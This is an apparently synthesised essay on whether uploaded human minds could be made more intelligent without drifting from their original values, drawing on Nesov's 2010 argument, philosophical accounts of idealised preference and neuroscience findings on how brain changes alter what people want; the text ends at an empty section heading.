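# The difficulty of preserving human preferences while incrementally increasing the intelligence of uploaded minds

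## Uploads and the argument about upgrading them

An upload is a particular person's mind running as software. To make one, engineers would copy the structure and workings of that person's brain in enough detail for a computer to carry on the same processes. Neuroscientists usually call this whole brain emulation, and the resulting program an emulation. Uploads come up in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence because they seem to offer a way around a hard problem, which is that a machine programmers design from scratch may turn out to have goals that no human shares. An upload would start with a person's goals. If its makers could then raise its intelligence a little at a time without changing what it wanted, they would end up with a superintelligence (a mind far better than any human at practically every kind of thinking) that still wanted what humans want.

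The objection to upgrading uploads is that nobody knows how to do it without changing what they want. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the discussion forum LessWrong, argued there in 2010 that upgrades will either make almost no difference to an upload's intelligence or change what it values.

### What makes a program an upload

A program can behave like a person without being an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation produces those outputs through the same internal chain of causes as the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model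 may capture the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

The same goes for what a person wants. A diary model would extrapolate its views on an unfamiliar choice from a limited record, while an emulation would reach its view through the same process the person would have used. People's hope for uploads depends on this difference.

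An upload can count as an emulation and still be a poor one. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured against recordings of the living brain, and they call it an open question which biological details a faithful copy needs. Candidates include the glial cells that surround neurons and the neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. If an upload lacked something that mattered to the person's motives, part of what the person cared about would be lost before any upgrade. This worry is real, but it is separate from the argument about upgrades. That argument starts from the original, meaning the upload before any change meant to make it more intelligent, and concerns what happens from there even if the copying went perfectly.

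*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two ways to get a mind into a computer. One gradually replaces parts of the brain, and the other scans the brain, loads the result into a computer and enhances it. Current research points towards scanning. Researchers first record activity in the living brain. After death they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, photograph the sections under an electron microscope and trace the neurons from one section to the next. They fit a computer model to both the recordings and the traced neurons. The scan destroys the brain, so anyone checking later whether the upload still resembled the person would have to rely on recordings, other people's memories and the upload's own account.

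No human upload exists, and nobody is close to making one. The best results so far are in very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed the full wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, and that whole-brain fly models reproduce some known circuit dynamics. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce particular behaviours. Simulations on large computing clusters have approached the scale of the human brain, but with much simplified biology. No method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and most models still leave out neuromodulation. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But a mouse has 70 million neurons, and Schons, in *Building Brains on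 a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and a further $7–21 billion for human proofreading. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre where one of the scientists who worked on the 2025 survey is based, says in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that a human emulation is likely a few decades away.

### What one can do with a mind in software

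Once a mind is a program, the people running it can do things to it that are impossible with a brain. The simplest is to run it faster. A faster computer carries out the same steps in less time, so an upload at a thousand times human speed would live through a year of thought in under nine hours. For the upload, this would be like living a long life at ordinary speed, except that the outside world would seem very slow.

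An upload's keepers can also copy it, which by itself produces more minds without making any of them more intelligent. Carl Shulman (2010) notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that emulations would be cheap to duplicate. The copies would be identical at first and then diverge as they had different experiences. He argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. These groups, which he calls superorganisms, might override human values, or they might help solve problems of global coordination.

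The technology for uploading a mind would also make it possible to save and restore one. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reported on a talk whose speaker wanted to escape bodily decline by backing up the information in a mind in several places. A backup would have a more immediate use for anyone upgrading an upload, who could store it, make a change, examine the result and restore the stored version if they disliked it. Surgeons and pharmacologists can't restore a brain to an earlier state in this way. But a backup helps only people who can tell that a change was for the worse and still want to reverse it.

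The argument is about editing uploads. In an emulation, the strength of every connection is a number in a file, and an engineer could change that number, add neurons, or alter the rules by which the upload learns. An upgrade is a change of this kind made to raise the upload's intelligence. Engineers would have complete access to the machinery but might understand very little of it. They can emulate a brain by reproducing its causes and effects without knowing which of them amount to, for example, a person's loyalty to an old friend. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, inferring a circuit's function from its structure is unsolved even for the small brains that researchers have already mapped. They mention the hope that AI with a brain-like architecture might be easier to align with human values, but deliberately leave the preservation of personality out of their survey.

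### The proposal of 2010 and the reply

People who discussed these matters in the 2000s and 2010s defined success as Friendly AI, a superintelligent system whose goals are reliably good by human standards. The Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is an early source for the term. They never quite agreed on how strict a standard it set. In comments on a post called *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, one person equated friendliness with preserving human preference, and another replied that preserving present preferences over very long periods was a separate and larger problem than the term usually covered. Nesov used the term in its demanding sense.

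On 1 March 2010, the LessWrong user inklesspen published "Hedging our Bets", which argued for pursuing whole brain emulation first. Friendly AI looked very hard to inklesspen because its designers would have to work out what human morality consists of, while an unfriendly AI might need little more than fast hardware. But the world already contains many fairly stable and sane intelligences, and inklesspen argued that once some of them were uploaded, the remaining task would be to speed up their improvement.

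Inklesspen asked readers to compare two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe to be friendly, examine it as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In the other, they upload a thousand of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. A few of the uploads might be sociopaths, or become so once they had power, but the rest could restrain them. Ordinary people also understand the danger of a bad person with too much power far better than that of a badly specified goal, so they would be more likely to notice weak safeguards. Inklesspen expected uploads to improve more slowly than an AI would, and saw this as an advantage because it would leave time to stop the process.

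The post was vague about how uploads would be improved. The concrete mechanism it gave was uploaded scientists designing more efficient computers, which would only run the same minds faster. Elsewhere it described humans becoming the self-improving intelligences themselves, which would require editing their minds. A thousand sane people would still be sane if they thought faster, but they might not be after several rounds of changes to their brains, and Nesov's reply addressed this problem directly.

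He also objected that work on slow-developing uploads would not slow down other kinds of AI. (A later essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that the partial understanding of the brain gained along the way would speed them up.) He wrote that people are crazy and that uploads would be too. His central point, which would apply even to an upload of a very sane person, was that it is very hard to raise an upload's intelligence step by step without affecting its preference, and practically impossible without a good theory of preference, which nobody has.

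### The argument in four premises

Nesov made the argument informally in a forum comment and filled in some of the steps only later in the thread. The steps are set out in order below.

1. What the upgrades must preserve is the upload's exact preference: the complete standard by which the person would judge outcomes after full information and reflection, supposing there is one.
2. Changes that bring real gains in intelligence tend to alter exact preference.
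3. Without a theory of preference, nobody can hold exact preference constant through such changes. A theory of preference would be a precise account of what an agent's preference is, able to say whether two different minds have the same one.
4. Once exact preference has changed, the change does not correct itself.

Therefore, while the theory is missing, upgrades will either achieve almost nothing or cause value drift. Value drift is a change in a person's exact preference, rather than in their beliefs, their mood, or what they happen to say and choose.

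Premise 1 determines what counts as failure. Nesov used "preference" to mean the standard that a person would want a very powerful AI to follow, rather than everyday tastes and opinions, which change all the time, mostly without harm. He and another participant spent much of the thread disputing whether "preference" was the right word for it. A fixed standard still allows growth, because it can include the wish that people should develop, and even that they should find out the results by their own effort. Nesov compared it to a program whose source code stays the same while the program runs in ways that nobody foresaw. He also thought that the standard contained a great deal of detail, and that losing even a fairly small part of it would be highly undesirable. An upload could therefore remain kind, sane and recognisably itself through its upgrades and still count as a failure.

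The danger comes from premise 2, a claim about how minds work. If intelligence and preference were as separate as a computer's processor and the files on its disk, engineers could upgrade intelligence without changing preferences, and they would need no theory to do it. Nesov offered no evidence in the comment that brains are organised differently, and claimed only that the separation is very hard to achieve. This is weaker than claiming that every gain in intelligence must disturb what a person wants.

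Premise 3 implies that engineers cannot rely on ordinary signs that a person is still the same, such as the upload keeping its friends, giving familiar answers to moral questions and saying that it feels like itself. Nesov thinks that nobody can hold constant a thing they do not understand, and that rules of thumb about human values break down when new abilities open up possibilities the rules never had to cover. A commenter named andreas argued more cautiously that the human mind may happen to let people become smarter without much change in preference, but that without a formal theory nobody has grounds for confidence that any particular intervention is harmless. This argument is easier to defend than Nesov's because it doesn't depend on how often upgrades go wrong, only on their makers being unable to tell. For someone deciding whether to go ahead, it may be nearly as worrying.

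Premise 4 concerns how preferences change over time. A system is stable around a point if small departures from it lead to corrections back towards it. Nesov held that an upload in the middle of a series of upgrades has no such stability. Suppose the first upgrade leaves it caring slightly less about something the original valued. The new version will judge the next upgrade by its own standard, by which nothing is missing, so it has no reason to restore what was lost. The next accidental shift will be unrelated to the last, so it will not cancel it out. The result is a random walk in which each step looks harmless but the distance from the starting point tends to grow. It ends when some version becomes intelligent and sane enough to stop and secure its own preference, which by then is no longer that of the original.

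This last premise is a response to another participant's proposal in the thread to make people smarter, see what values they arrive at, and let a large and diverse culture correct the individuals who go wrong. A rough method might be good enough if drift corrected itself, since early mistakes would disappear over time. But if drift does not correct itself, greater intelligence later on will not fix earlier errors, because the more intelligent mind will not regard them as errors.

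If the argument is right, the people running the uploads have two options. They can hold off on any real upgrade until a theory of preference exists, which gives them fast or numerous humans but no superintelligence. (How much such humans could do without altered minds is a separate question, as is whether uploads should come before other AI.) Or they can go ahead and eventually get what Nesov called a not-quite-Friendly AI. He allowed that uploads might help by working on the theory faster, but only if someone managed them very closely, because the same speed would also help people building dangerous systems. Andreas argued that anyone who had a theory of preference would have better uses for it than upgrading uploads, such as building a machine that acts on human preference directly. On this view, uploading does not avoid the hard part of Friendly AI, which is developing that theory.

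The participant who had trusted in a diverse culture granted much of this, including that emulation offered no guarantee and that the drift could be horrendous. But they thought upgraded people might also keep exactly the same preference and come to express it better, and that a small drift could be worth accepting if the alternative was to wait for a theory that arrived too late. They also objected that the argument gave no indication of how likely the bad outcome was.

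## What preference means, and when a change in it is drift

Participants in the 2010 thread agreed that upgrades might change what an upload wants, but not on whether this would be a loss. They disagreed in large part because they used the word "preference" to mean two different things.

### Expressed and exact preference

A person's expressed preference is what they say, choose or feel drawn to now. It can change from one day to the next, and it can be inconsistent. For example, someone may at once want to go to bed, want to finish a film and wish they cared less about films. Exact preference is the fixed standard in the first premise of Nesov's argument. His main opponent in the thread suggested calling this standard "exact preference" and the ordinary kind "complex preference".

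The opponent cared about preferences of the ordinary kind. Their own had changed over the years and humanity's had changed over the centuries, and they didn't think anyone would call this bad. People may even prefer to stay open to such changes. The opponent also doubted that people have an exact preference to find, and thought that looking for it by introspection might alter it. And if a person's preferences cause one another, the causes could run in loops instead of leading back to a fixed core.

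Nesov answered that changes in likes and wants don't show a change in preference as he meant it, since a fixed preference can include rules for how likes and wants should develop. He had compared preference to source code to make this point. For example, someone might believe all their life that they should hear the best arguments on each question and live by whatever convinces them. Their convictions could change in ways that would have astonished them at twenty, while that standard stayed the same.

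This deals with the worry that a fixed preference would rule out growth, but it doesn't show that real people have a fixed preference. Nesov also pointed out that a person favours the preference they have now, but would have favoured a different one ten years ago. So if people are content with how they have changed, that is only weak evidence that they lost nothing.

The opponent also hoped that upgraded people would keep their exact preference and only express it better. Suppose an upload has spent years trying to outdo a rival. After an upgrade, it realises that it mainly wanted its father's respect, and it loses interest in the rival. Its expressed preference has changed, though its exact preference may be the same. But if the upgrade had instead damaged the upload's ambition, it might give the same explanation. Telling the two cases apart would require an account of the upload's exact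 preference before the upgrade.

### Preference under ideal conditions

Philosophers were working on accounts of this kind well before 2010, mostly to explain what makes something good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how these accounts developed. The simplest theory is that a thing is good for someone if they want it. This fails when a person wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. The obvious repair is to count only what the person would want if they had the relevant information. But information is no use to someone who can't understand it, so defenders also have to imagine the person with enough intelligence to do so, and perhaps with experience of the lives they are choosing between.

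Richard Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind, and the desires that survive this are the rational ones. Brandt meant it to work through information alone, with no therapist urging one set of values over another.

A fully informed person may want things for themselves that wouldn't suit the person they started as. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems, which tells us little about what life would be good for the labourer. Peter Railton's version of the theory (1986) is meant to avoid this problem. On his account, a person's good is what their fully informed and rational self would want them to want in their actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who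 feels unwell and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest in this state. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1989) gives a more general formula, in which values are exactly the things people would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes does not value them. Lewis admitted that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if people had had different dispositions. This matters for uploads because engineers could edit an upload's dispositions. If the edited dispositions determined what was valuable for the upload, drift would be impossible by definition. A theory like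 Lewis's can identify drift only if it refers to the dispositions of the original.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on Friendly AI, applied the same idea to machines. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this want his volition. He proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had developed further together, but only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. In a later version, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the imagined people know everything the AI knows and know themselves perfectly.

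Yudkowsky also described three problems that can arise in extrapolating a person's wishes. The result may be unpredictable, which he calls spread. It may contradict itself, which he calls muddle, as when a person might be indignant if they got a banana and equally indignant if they didn't. It may also lie at a distance from the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would agree as soon as someone explained it; at medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument; and at long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

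These theories are of limited use for judging upgrades because each defines a person's true standard by imagining an improved version of the person. Yudkowsky says that "thinking faster" includes thinking with more neurons, and nobody could absorb full information about every possible life with an ordinary human brain. The ideal self is therefore an upgraded self, and the theories work only if the imagined upgrade is a good one. To check a real upgrade against the upload's exact preference, an engineer would already have to know which changes to a mind improve its judgement and which corrupt it.

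### Objections to the ideal self

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* summarises the argument on LessWrong. To compare two lives properly, the ideal self must know what each is like. Some experiences teach things that no description can convey, so it would have to live the lives itself. If it lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives affect how it experiences the later ones. Someone who remembers twenty years as a concert pianist can't find out what it is like to live contentedly in a village without ever having heard a piano. If instead it forgets each life before starting the next, it may judge the lives differently depending on which one it is living, and there is no obvious way to combine those judgments.

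Gwern replied that the argument depends on the ideal self never making a mistake, and that every method of moral judgement would fail this test. A reader of the summary suggested that if some of a person's informed selves would recommend one life and some the other, perhaps neither life is better for that person, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, explains it with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. An adviser that could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality left to prefer one to the other. Norlin thought Rosati had shown that such a being is hard to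 imagine, but not that it is impossible.

Rosati also argued that people may have no reason to care what their ideal selves want. A tactless person's ideal self needs empathy to grasp how much that person's remarks hurt their friends. But if the actual person has no empathy, they may not care what their ideal self wants. Norlin compares this to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis written in reply to Rosati, counts a person's ideals among their existing motives. On that view, the ideal self starts out with the person's own ideals,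 so its wishes are less alien to them.

According to Shemmer, Rosati also worried that making someone fully informed would change their personality so much that nobody could be sure the process had not introduced repugnant traits. Nesov later said something very similar about upgrading uploads, although Rosati was discussing a purely imaginary process. If she was right, the idealised version of a person can drift too, so it can't serve as a fixed point for measuring drift in anyone else.

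The philosopher Joe Carlsmith brought these problems together in "On the limits of idealized values" (2021). He contrasts humans with a robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a particular place in its design. One can make this robot more knowledgeable and intelligent and check that the instruction hasn't changed. He thinks humans have no such place, because their beliefs, values and habits of thought are thoroughly mixed together. Idealisation is supposed to turn this mixture into a coherent set of values. So one can't define the right procedure as the one that leaves a person's values unchanged, because on these theories the procedure determines what those values are.

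To show how far this might go, Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny machines. It says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, but it can't explain their appeal any further. Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies playing in the grass, and the galaxy-sized version tells him this would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, he would agree if he went through the same changes, but he doubts that this settles whether his enlarged self has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

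Letting the person choose the procedure raises the same problem, because people also have conflicting and possibly mistaken views about procedures. Letting the idealised person choose is circular, because we need a procedure to idealise the person in the first place. In 2005, David Enoch raised the more basic question of why anyone who thinks that desires make things valuable should want to idealise them at all. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct.

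Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are better thought of as advisers, and that deciding how far to trust them partly means choosing what kind of person to be. This weakens the first premise of Nesov's argument, which requires a single, very detailed standard for the upgrades to preserve. If parts of a person's standard are still unsettled, an upgrade that settles them one way removes nothing that was already in the standard.

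But the standard can still be settled in some cases. Carlsmith is confident that none of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagreed about other things. Yudkowsky similarly proposed that very distant future selves should have more power to forbid things than to demand them. An upload that came to enjoy cruelty would have drifted under any sensible idealisation of the original. Nesov's stronger claim, that even a small departure is a serious loss, is much harder to support if there is no exact standard to depart from.

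### Changes that are not drift

A person's preferences can change because they learn a fact. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot with no consciousness. If Alfred found this out, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness but would still care about the happiness of real dogs. To check whether an upload's preferences changed for this reason, one could tell an unmodified copy of the original the same fact and see if its preferences changed in the same way. That would work only for facts the original could understand.

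People also revise their means. One contributor to a later LessWrong discussion suggested asking why a person has a goal, then why they want that, and so on until the only answer left is that they just want it. Goals earlier in the chain can change without any drift. For example, many people take Ozempic, a drug that reduces hunger, because they want to live longer or be slimmer. They deliberately change how much they want to eat to get something they already wanted.

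Another contributor replied that the line between means and ends is blurred in humans. Humans evolved to want to drink almost as an end in itself, although drinking is useful mainly because it keeps the body alive. Many people have never sorted their goals into means and ends, and might not be able to. A man who took up running for his health may now love it for its own sake. If engineers treated his running as a mere means and removed his desire to run once his body no longer needed exercise, they would take away something he cared about.

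Moral growth is harder to separate from drift, because there may be no new fact or better method to explain the change. Carlsmith imagines a woman, Cindy, who wants to raise the average level of welfare. After learning that this view has some very counterintuitive implications, she decides to raise the total instead. One could say that she always cared about something her old principle expressed badly, or that she has come to care about something else. By Nesov's definition, the change is growth if her exact preference already favoured it. But exact preferences can't be observed directly, so in practice one would have to rely on signs, and the most natural sign is approval.

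### Approval before, afterwards and of the process

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to consent. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he tells her he releases her from the promise.

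The young man disapproves of the change beforehand and the older man approves of it afterwards, so counting his judgements at different times doesn't settle which to follow. Parfit contrasts the case with someone who asks a friend never to give them cigarettes, even if they beg. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds judgement, but the nobleman's judgement is unimpaired. Parfit suggests that the wife may still regard herself as bound to the young man she married, of whom her husband is only a later self. On this view, a person's survival over time, which Parfit compares to a nation's, consists of connections of memory, character and intention that can be stronger or weaker.

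This helps explain why the wife might keep her promise, but it doesn't show that the young man's ideals were better. To judge whether he has drifted, we would want to know how he lost them, which Parfit leaves open. If he had discovered that giving away the land would cause a famine, he would have learned something, and his younger self might well have agreed. If years of comfort had made him stop caring about the peasants, his younger self would have had good reason to object. Parfit's view also gives some support to Nesov's opponent, who thought a small drift might be acceptable. If survival is a matter of degree, losing what one cares about may be too.

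In L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014), a person has a single chance to become a vampire. No human knows what it is like to be one, and becoming one will also change what the person cares about. Friends who have already become vampires all say it is wonderful. The person's approval beforehand would mean little, because they don't know what they would be approving, and the friends are judging by the preferences of vampires. Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the general difficulty. We can't use preference to break the tie between two lives until we decide which preference to use.

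Paul argues that people can't make such a choice rationally by imagining how each outcome would feel, but that they can decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like. An upload considering a large upgrade would be in much the same position, and copies of it that had already taken the upgrade would be like the vampire friends. Their enthusiasm would be equally compatible with drift and real improvement. This fits andreas's cautious version of the argument, that nobody can tell which has happened.

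Approval beforehand counts for more in the case Agnes Callard discusses in *Aspiration* (2018). An aspirant is someone trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have, such as a student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music. She can't yet say exactly what is good about it, but she knows her present reasons are incomplete and expects the class to give her better ones. She approves of the change in outline before it happens, works toward it at each stage, and is glad of the result. This is growth if anything is, and it shows that a person can reasonably endorse a change without being able to foresee its details.

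A slow series of upgrades might resemble the way a music student works hard, step by step, to acquire values she only dimly understands. The upload could study each change, practise with its new abilities and decide for itself whether to go further. But a music student has teachers, and she can get to know people who have loved music for decades. The first upload to go far beyond human intelligence would have no such people to learn from. A recruit to a cult may also acquire his values through hard, gradual work, so we need some standard for which processes deserve trust to distinguish him from the music student.

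Carlsmith discusses a suggestion of this kind, for which he thanks Carl Shulman. Persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who could talk people into anything. This is a useful warning sign, but it can't be the whole answer. Most people would have become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few regard that attachment as brainwashing. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. It works because of its content, yet it is unclear whether an altruist should want to read it.

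Suppose an upload agrees to an upgrade that enlarges its working memory. Afterwards it remembers its children perfectly and can predict better than before what will make them happy, but it no longer cares whether they are. It isn't distressed, and says that its attachment was a leftover of evolution and that it can now spend its time on more interesting things. The original would have been horrified. Parfit quotes a passage from Proust about this fear, in which people who dread losing those they love also dread the day when they will no longer mind.

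An upload's contentment after an upgrade is almost no evidence that the upgrade went well. As Carlsmith observes of brainwashing, anyone able to turn a person into a paperclip maximiser could probably also make them regard the process as seeing the light. Regret would be more informative, because if the upload said it had lost something and wanted it back, the change would have failed even by the upload's new standards. So people running uploads should pay attention to complaints after an upgrade but take little comfort from their absence.

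How the indifference came about matters more. Extra working memory is not a reason to care less about one's children, and if the upgrade damaged the attachment directly, it would have done so whoever the children were. That is drift on almost any account, even though the original consented to a better memory, because it would have refused had it known how the upgrade would affect its attachment. The case would be harder to judge if the upgrade left the attachment intact and the upload later concluded by reasoning that it shouldn't favour its own children over anyone else's. The original might accept the argument after hearing it, reject it, or be unable to follow it.

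Yudkowsky advises people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. Applied to uploads, this would mean keeping an upgrade only if the original would accept the resulting changes in its preferences after hearing them explained. The rule would exclude the upload that stopped loving its children, but allow a good deal of learning and growth. However, it works only for small increases in intelligence. A superintelligence would presumably have reasons that no human could follow, so the original could neither approve of them nor sensibly reject them.

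### Drift and power

Some people think that drift in individuals is much less important than drift in whoever holds power. Nesov claimed that drift doesn't correct itself "if the deviated-preference agency has control". The nobleman's case shows why that condition matters. His ideals faded, but the peasants would still get the land, because he had let his wife decide while he still cared about them.

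In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant said that agents usually have reason to preserve their values, because they are more likely to achieve their goals if they keep wanting to. This participant thought that most people would also want to keep their fundamental values for their own sake. Another doubted this, because in a world run by a powerful agent that reliably acted on human preference, individuals would no longer need to protect their values to get what they wanted. People might even decide, on reflection, that it is good for individuals to change in ways nobody planned. The agent would have to keep its own standard fixed, and it could make sure that the changes in everyone else did not end in madness. Even in such a world, the family of the upload that stopped loving its children would have lost something.

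On this view, upgrading an upload with little power is mainly a risk to that upload and the people close to it. But the proposal to reach superintelligence through uploads would give the most power to the minds that had changed the most. Handing control to a separate AI would help only if the AI's standard did not change. A third contributor imagined an AI that always does what living people want and helps them alter themselves when they ask. Each time people changed, the AI would adopt their new wishes and help with the next change. The contributor compared this to a self-driving car that steers wherever a weather vane fixed to its front points. To avoid this, someone would have to decide whose preferences, from which time, the AI should keep to.

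## How altering a brain alters what it wants

Nesov thought that any upgrade large enough to matter would probably change what an upload wants, but he didn't explain how. There are three fairly concrete ways it could happen. The parts of the brain that do the thinking may also do some of the wanting, so engineers who alter one alter the other. If engineers make many altered copies of an upload and keep the cleverest, they also keep whatever else is different about it. And where nobody understands how a piece of the brain works, engineers may fill the gap with whatever makes the upload perform well, whether or not the upload still wants the same things. (An upload might also change its mind because it reasons better, but that could happen even if the upgrade went perfectly.)

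The evidence comes from people with ordinary brains and concerns expressed preference, such as which of two sums of money someone takes, whether they gamble, or what music they put on. Premise 2 is about exact preference, so a treatment that changes what people choose supports it only to the extent that the change would persist after they were informed and had reflected.

### Thinking and wanting in the same circuits

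A traditional chess program searches through moves with one piece of code and scores positions with another, so a programmer can deepen the search without changing how positions are scored. Nobody has found such a separation in the brain. Someone deciding whether to take a job abroad has to imagine living there, keep several considerations in mind at once and feel how much each matters. The prefrontal cortex takes part in all of this, working in loops with deeper structures that respond to reward. These circuits also share chemicals such as dopamine, which affects how well prefrontal neurons hold information, how strongly people learn from rewards and how hard they will work to get one. An engineer who adjusted an upload's dopamine system to improve its memory might well change its ambitions too.

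The best-studied link between intelligence and wanting concerns patience. Delay discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Delaying Gratification is Smart* gives the example of choosing between $1,000 now and $4,000 in ten years. Shamosh, DeYoung and colleagues, in *Individual differences in delay discounting*, measured discounting, intelligence and working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it) in about a hundred healthy adults, and scanned their brains during a memory task. The more intelligent participants discounted less. Activity in the left anterior prefrontal cortex correlated with both intelligence and patience, and statistically accounted for part of the link between them. An engineer trying to improve an upload's memory would probably want to work on this region,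 which might also make the upload more patient, though the study doesn't prove that it would.

Studies of brain injury also suggest that altering a brain alters what it wants. In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) cite research in which people with damage to emotional areas were less averse to risk than other people, and people with damage to areas involved in reasoning paid less attention to the future. They also describe a model in which two systems compete to control a person's choices. The emotional system produces aversion to risk and a preference for immediate rewards, while the cognitive system gives more weight to the long term.

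If this model is right, even a clean separation between the cognitive and emotional systems would not protect an upload's preferences. Its choices would depend on the balance between the two, and upgrading the cognitive system would shift that balance even if the emotional system stayed the same. Whether this would count as drift is a separate question. A dieter who stops snacking is getting more of what he wanted all along. But someone who could no longer enjoy a spontaneous afternoon at the beach, because he always saw what else he might do with the time, would have lost something.

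Drugs provide more direct evidence that changing the brain changes what people want. Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine's receptors. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) checked 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and eating. They found at least one of these in 17.1 per cent of patients taking an agonist and in 6.9 per cent of the others. The study compared patients at a single point in time and didn't assign the drugs at random, so it can't show by itself that the agonists were responsible. However, the compulsions often begin after patients start the drug and fade when doctors reduce the dose. People without Parkinson's who take agonists for restless legs can develop them too.

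Doctors prescribed the drugs to help patients move, and some of the patients became gamblers. More than four in five of those on the drugs had none of these problems, though, so even changing a chemical system that operates across much of the brain doesn't always disturb motives enough for a clinician to notice. Patients who recover often regret what they did, which suggests that their considered standards survived the treatment but the drug produced urges too strong for those standards to control. In the terms used here, the expressed preferences had changed, but the exact preference perhaps had not.

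Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) described a 59-year-old Dutch man who had suffered from severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for most of his life. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a structure involved in reward, and the stimulation relieved his symptoms. He had never been a great music lover, and listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and some Dutch songs. Some months into the treatment he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, was deeply moved, and from then on wanted to listen to nothing else. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

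This is a single patient, but his taste in music changed back when the current stopped, so the stimulation very likely caused the change. Nobody planning the operation would have thought to ask what music he liked. He was also quite happy with the change. A love of Johnny Cash is harmless, and it may fit with everything he would care about on reflection. If the current had changed how he felt about his wife, it would be much harder to say that the change was harmless or that it fit with what he cared about.

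The drugs and electrodes weren't meant to make anyone cleverer. Other experiments provide evidence about thinking itself by making people temporarily worse at it. In one that Dohmen and colleagues cite, people who had to remember a seven-digit number were more likely than others to choose an unhealthy snack over a healthier one they would enjoy less. In another, a similar burden on memory made people's choices more impatient and more averse to risk. These results are causal because the experimenters imposed the burden. The experimenters changed only how much of the participants' memory was free and didn't act on the brain's reward system.

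Evidence is mixed on whether improving working memory changes how much people discount future rewards. In 2011, Warren Bickel and colleagues studied 27 people in treatment for stimulant addiction. Those who received working-memory training discounted future rewards much less afterwards, while those who did control sessions that made little demand on memory didn't change. This suggested that strengthening an ability had changed a preference. Rass and colleagues (2015) then randomly assigned 56 methadone patients to memory training or a control programme. The training improved performance on some memory tests but had no significant effect on discounting, whether the money was real or imaginary.

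The second trial is one of the few in which researchers improved a mental ability and also checked whether a preference had changed. Its result is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to upgrade uploads. But the gains were small and appeared mainly on tests that resembled the training, so they were hardly an increase in general intelligence. With 56 participants, the trial could also easily have missed a modest change in patience.

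### Keeping the cleverest copy

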